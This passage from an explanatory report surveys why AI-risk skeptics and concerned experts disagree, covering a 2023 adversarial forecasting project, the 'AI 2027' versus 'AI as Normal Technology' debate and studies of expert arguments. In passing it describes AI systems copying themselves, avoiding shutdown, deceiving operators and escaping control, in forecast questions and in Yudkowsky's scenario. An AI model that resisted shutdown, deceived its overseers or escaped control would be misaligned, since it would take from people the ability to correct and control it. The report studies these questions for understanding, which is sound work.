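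The project lasted eight weeks, and the institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics had extra reading, including a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. Most of the debate took place in writing on an online forum built for the project. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarize each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when exchanges became combative.

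The skeptics' median estimate of catastrophic AI risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typo. Measured in odds, the concerned median was 333 times the skeptical median at the start and 208 times at the end.

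Much of that movement came from the news. GPT-4 had just appeared, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited this reaction, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason. The institute had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so nobody can say how much the debate contributed.

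Some members of the two groups nearly agreed by the end, when the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%. But the medians were far apart even on a question that did not require near-extinction. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%.

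### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap, starting with the critics' idea that the two sides didn't know each other's arguments. In a final survey, they asked everyone to list the three best arguments on each side.

The skeptics argued that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everybody is hard, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned experts listed almost the same points when they wrote on the skeptics' behalf. The skeptics could also explain why the concerned experts worried about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and careless AI companies. They attributed one further argument to the concerned experts, who made it much less often themselves, that extreme dangers call for caution even when they are unlikely. This is probably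 the easiest argument for a skeptic to appreciate, because a skeptic can accept it and still put the risk at 0.1%.

The evidence against this first explanation is good but not conclusive. The researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and they didn't directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. People can also summarize an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Still, the skeptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project, so it is unlikely that they hadn't heard the case for concern.

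### How to score a crux

The second explanation was that the two sides expect different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once they know how those years turned out. To test this, the participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the main dispute. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four.

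For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen. A question is a good crux for someone if the answer would change their estimate a lot and they are unsure what the answer will be. An alarming event is therefore a poor crux for someone who is almost certain it won't happen.

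Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance of a piece of good news by 2030. If it comes, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%; otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, as Bayes' rule requires.

The score measures how much of the person's uncertainty the answer is expected to remove. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is:

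uncertainty = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

This measure of uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, it is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%. The expected uncertainty after learning the answer is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.231. Learning the answer therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.013 on average, which is 5% of the original 0.244. Knowing for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe would remove all of it.

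The median concerned participant's best question scored about this well, and the median skeptic's best scored nearly 10%. But people had different favorites, and no question that closed by 2030 scored above 2.5% for the median member of either group. The table gives the groups' median answers on six of the questions. (Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't describe any single person.)

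| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if it doesn't | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that leading AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
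| The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The last row shows a disagreement that doesn't matter to the main dispute. The groups were 70 points apart on whether the US would require testing, but the answer wouldn't change either group's median estimate of the risk. The same was true of other popular topics, such as whether AI would speed up US economic growth or divide Democrats from Republicans.

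Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming worried, and the concerned from alignment researchers becoming less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference to them. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants planned to change their minds just to conform. More likely, each participant assumed that people with good judgment would change their minds only if they had good evidence. The skeptics evidently didn't think alignment researchers had that kind of judgment. The concerned gave superforecasters' opinions a little more weight than the skeptics gave alignment researchers' opinions.

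### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The question in the table's first row did the most to reduce disagreement. It concerned METR, then known as ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. One of the two versions of this question was the best way to reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

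Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find these abilities. Blake's estimate would rise only to 0.22% if it did and stay just under 0.2% if it didn't. Yael thought the chance was 31.5%, and would move to 30.5% if METR found the abilities and 19.4% if it didn't. Finding them would therefore widen the gap to about 30 points, while not finding them would narrow it to about 19.

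The researchers calculated the expected gap by weighting these two outcomes using a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, a compromise between Blake's and Yael's forecasts. The expected gap is about one point smaller than the initial gap, a reduction of 5.35% on the logarithmic scale they use to measure disagreement.

The expected narrowing is so small partly because Yael's two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely Yael thinks each one is, average to the present 22.9%, so Yael expects no narrowing. The calculation shows some narrowing only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does. If Blake is right, Yael will probably end up less worried.

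A crux can close most of the gap between two people's forecasts only if they disagree strongly about whether an event will happen but agree on how it would affect the risk. The report imagines that Alice puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once 2030 arrives and they know whether the growth happened, they will agree almost completely. The real participants never found a question that would settle so much of their disagreement.

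The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect those estimates to rise. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their average later estimate would then exceed 0.1%. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but this skeptic saw only a 1% chance of that. So most of the expected convergence comes from futures in which the abilities don't appear and the concerned experts lower their estimates a little.

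The same event can also mean different things to different people. Some concerned participants would be less worried if METR found these abilities, because that would mean the tests had worked and caught the problem in time. A skeptic who imagines an AI resisting shutdown may think of a technicality, while a concerned participant may think of a system that defeats powerful governments.

The five percent figure is for one question. Several warning signs appearing together might move the skeptics much further, but the researchers didn't ask about that. Better cruxes may also exist that nobody in the project thought of. However, even a perfect record of events up to 2030 would leave 70 years of the forecast unresolved.

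### The next thousand years

The researchers found much stronger support for the third explanation, that the two groups expect different things in the long term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450, while three of the eleven skeptics said never.

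Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few percent of tasks may stay difficult for a long time, as they have for self-driving cars, and robots may lag behind software. People may also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned.

The groups came closest to agreeing when the researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included human extinction, a halving of the population and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10, all caused by AI or its misuse.

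| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up exactly. The two groups differ mainly on timing. The concerned group expects nearly all the danger to come before 2100, while the skeptics expect it to be spread over centuries.

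However, the agreement in the bottom row is weaker than it appears, because the list combines extinction with much milder outcomes and the two sides didn't expect the same ones. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.02%. The skeptics were slightly more worried than the concerned participants about people misusing AI in ways that make life miserable. Timing also matters a great deal for policy, since a danger that arrives in 2300 would give people generations longer to prepare than one that arrives in 2045. Nobody has shown that they can forecast such outcomes a thousand years ahead.

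Still, many of the skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, which makes it hard to say they think AI is safe. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Agreeing on how AI will change the economy wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement about risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Every skeptic's figure was lower than every concerned participant's. But ten participants thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Both groups were split. Some argued that if an AI produced so much wealth, people must be able to control it, while others thought an AI that useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

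### Disagreements that go beyond AI

The last explanation was that the groups disagree about how the world works and what counts as good evidence, whatever the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues based this on what participants wrote and said during the project. They didn't test it separately, so it is more an informed interpretation than a measured result.

One concerned participant, called Teshi in the report, said the two groups differ in which outcome they think needs explaining. Skeptics tend to list the steps that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. The concerned tend to do the same for the steps that must all happen for humanity to survive. With five steps at even odds, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives a 97% chance. Both groups said that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about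 which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

The skeptics also put more trust in past rates of change, while the concerned experts put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The researchers don't know why people prefer one kind of reasoning to the other, but they suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all play a part.

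### How much can 22 people show?

The project had so few participants that many of the crux rankings could be due to chance. The institute also chose people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how far apart experts are in general. People with strong opinions may also be harder to persuade than those in the middle.

Open Philanthropy paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants and suggested reading for the skeptics, all of which could have biased the results. But any such bias should have helped to persuade the skeptics, and they barely changed their views. A bigger problem is that the concerned participants came largely through one network, built around Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Worried researchers from elsewhere might have made a different case.

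The skeptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned experts and studied the other side's arguments more closely, but they changed their estimates less, at least in percentage points. This is hard to interpret because the concerned experts might have moved further if they had done as much work. The two sides also communicated only by text and video calls, and Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether meeting in person over a longer period would work better.

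The estimates of how much a crux would help depend on people knowing how they will react to future events, and there are signs that they don't. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates of the risk, but several then lowered them substantially because policymakers had started paying attention. Concerned participants also predicted what their estimates would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, their median answer was 37%, higher than their starting point. In the version they considered for about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their starting point.

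One reply to the disappointing results is that an adversarial collaboration can succeed without changing anyone's mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, though neither side had won.

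The 2023 project made ignorance of the arguments a much less plausible explanation for the disagreement, and it identified which developments by 2030 each side would take seriously. Knowing those developments helps people decide which tests to run and which events to watch. Scholars who disagree about an existing phenomenon can run a study together to see who was right, but no study can show skeptics and concerned experts what will happen by 2100. The project's results will therefore disappoint anyone who hoped that discussion would produce a shared estimate of the risk.

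### The search for a near-term disagreement

Another group of opponents came from the teams behind two widely read essays published in April 2025. "AI 2027" predicted that AI would transform the world within a decade, while "AI as Normal Technology" predicted that it would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both teams attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

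They described their shared views in a joint essay published in Asterisk that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft. Both teams thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. They defined it as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper.

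Some of this agreement is weak. "AI 2027" only barely accepted the point about 2029, since the team's own median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Other points are about what is possible, which people with very different expectations can agree on. The two sides also disagreed about what high benchmark scores would mean. "AI as Normal Technology" expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, however well the AI did on tests.

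As in the workshop, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed less about the near future than about extinction. The 2023 groups did disagree about many near-term events, but most of those events had little bearing on their estimates of the risk. In both cases, the next few years will do little to settle who is right. The essay's authors are working together on measurements that might show earlier which future is coming.

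The two teams found it easier to agree on policy. Both want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check those measures, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They want governments to employ people who understand the technology. They think nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers, and that a rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous. People can support all of this without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. One of the 2023 skeptics similarly argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance.

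The list doesn't include a pause in AI development or other measures that would make sense only if the risk were high. The teams also disagree about how much their shared measures would help. Both say that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. But "AI as Normal Technology" expects other controls to help manage AI's effects, while "AI 2027" expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

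## Which underlying beliefs keep the two sides apart?

The organizers of the 2023 project suspected that broader assumptions divide skeptics from the concerned, but they did not test this. Other researchers have since used interviews and surveys to look for the beliefs behind the estimates, and two groups that wrote rival essays have tried to explain their assumptions to each other.

### Where the arguments part ways

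In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, where prominent people on both sides have talked for two or three hours at a time. They covered nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

The models first summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the results and produced a final version. Guests often leave part of an argument unsaid, so the models also filled in missing premises, on the assumption that the speaker meant the argument to be coherent. About three-quarters of all conclusions rested on at least one of these added premises.

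Of these conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, and the models classed 106 as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classed the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the pairs. The researchers then looked for premises that contradicted each other and picked out the root disagreements, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement first.

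| Kind of premise | Example from the interviews | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | If some AIs go rogue, people can use good ones to stop them | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
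| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causes and forecasts make up 39% of the guests' premises but 66% of their root disagreements. Facts about the past and present are the most common kind of premise, but they produce only half as many root disagreements as they would if guests disagreed about every kind equally often. This is partly to be expected, since people who want to persuade an audience tend to start from facts it already accepts. Still, it suggests that more facts about today's AI would not resolve most of these disagreements.

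The low figure for values probably isn't due to guests leaving their values unstated. The models labelled unstated values as well as stated ones, and marked 42.5% of the evaluative premises as implicit. In a separate, smaller debate about AI and human relationships, the same method found that values and definitions made up about 40% of root disagreements, so it would probably have found such conflicts in the extinction debate had they been there. Koçak and colleagues add that the 2023 project, in which opponents argued for weeks, also pointed to disagreements about causes and forecasts rather than morals.

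### LeCun and Yampolskiy

In one of the pairs, Yann LeCun puts P(doom) at 0% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at almost 100%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

LeCun concludes that AI's catastrophic risks are manageable and that people overstate them. He doesn't expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to arrive suddenly. He expects engineers to start with systems as smart as a cat and work up from there, adding safeguards as they go, much as they refined jet engines over decades. If some AIs go rogue, he thinks people can use the good ones against them. He also argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

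Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. He argues that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and that guaranteeing their safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. People can recover from mistakes in ordinary cybersecurity, but not from an existential catastrophe.

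The models found seven contradictions between these arguments and traced them to three underlying disagreements. The two men disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AIs could make a rogue AI's damage recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is evidence about a danger that allows no second try. The models traced the other four contradictions, including the one between the jet engine and perpetual motion machine analogies, to the disagreement about gradual improvement. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, and they mostly agree about what AI can do today.

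The models may have given too much weight to speed. Yampolskiy could accept LeCun's view that progress will be gradual and still keep his conclusion, because a system that improves gradually could still end up modifying itself. The two conclusions don't contradict each other on their own. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, yet most people consider flying safe enough, and the industry learns from each crash. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree because Yampolskiy thinks the first serious AI failure could leave no chance to learn from it.

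### How far to trust the models' reading

The models' judgments are a weak point of the study. DeepSeek and Claude both found a given contradiction on the final list only 74% of the time, and they agreed on its exact location 60% of the time. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check whether the contradictions were real or what kind they were. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. For example, the models put LeCun's claim that engineers can build in commands such as "obey humans" under facts, though he and Yampolskiy disagree about whether such commands would hold.

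The guests of one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, and this podcast favors scientific and technical arguments. The analysis may pair a remark from 2018 with one from 2026, and what people say in public may differ from their private reasons. But the main pattern within the sample is fairly solid. Koçak and colleagues estimate that causes are overrepresented among root disagreements by 6 to 17 percentage points, even after allowing for the same conclusions appearing in many pairs.

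They also admit that their scheme has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as evidence. In one interview, Marc Andreessen complained that arguments about AI and extinction contain no testable predictions. In another, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI might deceive its operators, exploit security holes and escape. The models classified this as a disagreement about a fact, but it is at least partly about which kinds of claims people should take seriously.

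### A tool or an agent

Field (2025) found a similar divide among less famous experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked 111 people with training or experience in AI what they believed about the technology and how well they knew certain safety concepts. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These are tendencies, and the two groups overlap. In the whole sample, 77%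 agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew safety concepts were generally more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight," which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI. Among the rest, 41% agreed. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

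The link is modest and doesn't show that the worried experts are right. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The belief could also come before the knowledge, because people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to study it, while those who find the idea far-fetched stop reading early. People who know a great deal about astrology are probably more likely than most to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. A skeptic could also argue that the worried experts are the ones who lack relevant knowledge, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning.

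Teaching people the arguments has done little to reduce skepticism, which suggests that ignorance isn't its main cause. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, one of which was a news story that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on it and hardly changed their views either.

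The sample has its own problems. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the fellowship program that supported the study.

### Two accounts of how AI changes the world

A worldview is a linked set of assumptions, concepts and standards of evidence that a person uses to interpret new facts. The joint essay describes the common ground between two of the most developed worldviews about AI.

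Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but they object to treating it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Researchers improve a model, companies build products from it, users learn to work with those products, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to shape the result.

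They have examples of how slowly a technology can spread into everyday use. Before GPT-5 came out, under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and under 7% of its paying users chose its more capable "reasoning" models on a given day, according to figures from Sam Altman cited by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. Prospect recalls that in the 2010s Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when he said it.

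AI can't remove many of these barriers by redesigning itself, because they lie outside it. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the harm from not modernizing is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. They treat this as a separate argument, so a reader could accept that AI will spread slowly and still fear losing control of it.

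The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the "AI 2027" team. They expect AI to begin recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, doing the research needed to build better AI, which then does the research faster still. They think this would soon produce systems so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

On this view, cautious hospitals can't slow things down much, because the loop runs inside AI labs, which are lightly regulated and quick to use their own newest models. A lab with superintelligence could then use it to overcome other barriers, such as by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The team also doubts that the barriers are as firm as they look. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show that safety limits how fast AI can learn in the real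 world. The team replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and sees no reason why future AIs should always need more practice than people do.

### Why they name different cruxes

The AI Futures Project calls self-improvement the "key point of disagreement," but the original "normal technology" essay barely discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't a crux for them because the barriers to building and deploying powerful AI would remain however well AI improved its own design. If labs fully automated AI research tomorrow, the AI Futures Project would expect superintelligence to follow, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect better models whose adoption would still depend on the same companies, courts and hospitals.

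For the same reason, only one side treats news about AI's abilities as evidence in the dispute. In 2025, some people moved toward the "normal technology" view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a mistake, since they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance quickly. They wrote that a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view either. In Bayesian terms, they give both events a likelihood ratio of about 1. For the AI Futures team, a breakthrough in AI's ability to do research would have a ratio well above 1, because their other predictions depend on that ability.

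Both sides can accept the same statistic and interpret it differently. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor took the second figure as a sign that AI adoption was shallower than the headlines implied. The AI Futures Project answered that hours are a poor measure of importance, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and a government official could get a whole tariff policy from an AI in one session.

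The two teams also disagree about what a useful answer looks like. When the "AI 2027" team asks what the world will look like in 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a scenario, because they think such forecasts make sense only within the other worldview. They also warn that mixing the two accounts may produce an inconsistent one. But someone can still be unsure which account is right, and giving each a 50% chance leads to an intermediate estimate of the risk without requiring a middle worldview.

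### Could either side turn out to be wrong?

Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview can be tested, even though an AI breakthrough alone wouldn't threaten it. Someone who says that a faster engine won't shorten a drive through heavy traffic should reconsider if the drive gets shorter, not when a faster engine comes out. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor should reconsider if AI transforms whole industries within months or escapes the kinds of control they recommend. They have also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They plan to measure when AI agents become capable enough for major effects in particular fields, which would show whether barriers outside the technology delay those effects.

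Parts of their view are harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say it seems almost tautological to those who share it, and that it is as much a prescription as a prediction. If companies gave AI free rein and disaster followed, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had ignored their advice. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is awkward for their claim that harm comes with deployment, because the harm came from a company's test rather than a product in use. They might answer that running agents that can reach another firm's systems is already deployment, but if "deployment" is defined that broadly, it's hard to see what would disprove the claim.

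Narayanan has since made the view easier to test by naming a development after which the framework might no longer apply. He had earlier said, in remarks quoted by O'Reilly, that self-improvement wouldn't be an exception to the usual patterns of diffusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as through self-improvement. He isn't very worried about this, and he still thinks that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

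The AI Futures team expects AI self-improvement to begin within a window of 2 to 10 years, which closes in about 2035. If it hasn't begun by then, the team's central prediction will have been wrong. A quiet year before then hardly counts against the team, because it expects progress to follow a smooth curve that becomes very steep. Some people at the labs expect to find out sooner. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

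Even if AI began improving itself, that wouldn't show that self-improvement leads to catastrophe, and this part of the concerned side's argument is harder to test in time. Tests can show whether an AI deceives its operators or finds security holes, which are early steps in Yudkowsky's story. But in his story a superintelligent AI hides its escape and leaves a decoy behind, so an AI that seems well behaved is also consistent with the story. Good behavior by very capable AI can therefore reassure anyone who accepts that possibility only a little. Andreessen's complaint is unfair as a criticism of the early steps of the argument but has more force against the last one.

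### Past technologies or a new species

*Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of the podcast The Ezra Klein Show, discussed whether AI is like a new species or similar enough to past technologies for them to serve as a guide. A person's answer determines which past cases they use to judge what is likely. Forecasters call this set of cases a comparison class.

No technology has ever wiped out humanity, but that record supports a very low estimate of the risk from AI only if it includes many comparable technologies. By a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has never happened in *n* comparable cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Someone who counts 20 past technologies as comparable to AI would get 1/22, or about 4.5%. To reach the median skeptic's 0.12%, they would have to count about 830. Few people think there have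 been hundreds of inventions as important as electricity, so a skeptic needs other reasons too, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived.

The concerned prefer to compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in their original essay that species can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. In their view, humans became powerful through their tools, and AI is one more tool, so they would compare AI with people who have AI rather than with people alone. The AI Futures Project answered that it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could make good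 predictions about either Mozart or the shrew without knowing that.

Neither class fits perfectly. AI resembles past technologies because companies design and sell it, but it would resemble a species if it pursued its own goals. Choosing between the classes therefore depends on whether AI is a tool or an agent, which the two sides already dispute. Koçak and colleagues found the same split among the podcast guests. Optimists argued that AI has no drive to dominate because people, not evolution, designed it, while pessimists argued that most goals a superintelligence might have leave no place for humans.

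The two sides could also agree that AI will spread slowly and still disagree about whether it is like past technologies. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A new species could also spread slowly at first.

### How far to trust a long argument

The 2023 project found that the concerned side trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the other side did. Such arguments are hard to avoid because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom).

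*The Economics of p(doom)* splits the probability of catastrophe into four parts. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four things to happen, each with the same probability given the ones before. Someone who gives each step 67% arrives at 20%, the median estimate among concerned people in 2023, while someone who gives each step 18.6% arrives at 0.12%, the median among skeptics. They differ by a factor of less than four on each step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore lead to conclusions that look impossible to reconcile.

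A skeptic can also reach a low estimate of the risk without rejecting any particular step in the argument. Suppose they can't find a flaw in an argument that would justify an estimate of 20%, but they think only one in a hundred arguments of this kind is sound, and they see no other source of danger. Their estimate is then 0.2%. Answering their objections one by one won't change it much, because they doubt the whole method. Some of the pessimists on the podcast replied that people can't learn to control a superintelligence by trial and error if the first failure may be fatal, so waiting for direct evidence could mean waiting too long.

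Skeptics also rely on long arguments. Across the topics Koçak and colleagues studied, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. LeCun's argument had 15 premises, compared with 8 for Yampolskiy's. LeCun reached his conclusion by three separate routes, but his premises address rogue AI, biological weapons and AI-driven persuasion in turn, so a mistake about one could leave that danger unanswered. Narayanan and Kapoor's case also has several steps, since it requires enough of the barriers between the lab and the world to hold. Someone who distrusts long arguments about unfamiliar technology therefore has a reason to doubt the reassuring ones too.

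## Can forecasting records show who is right?

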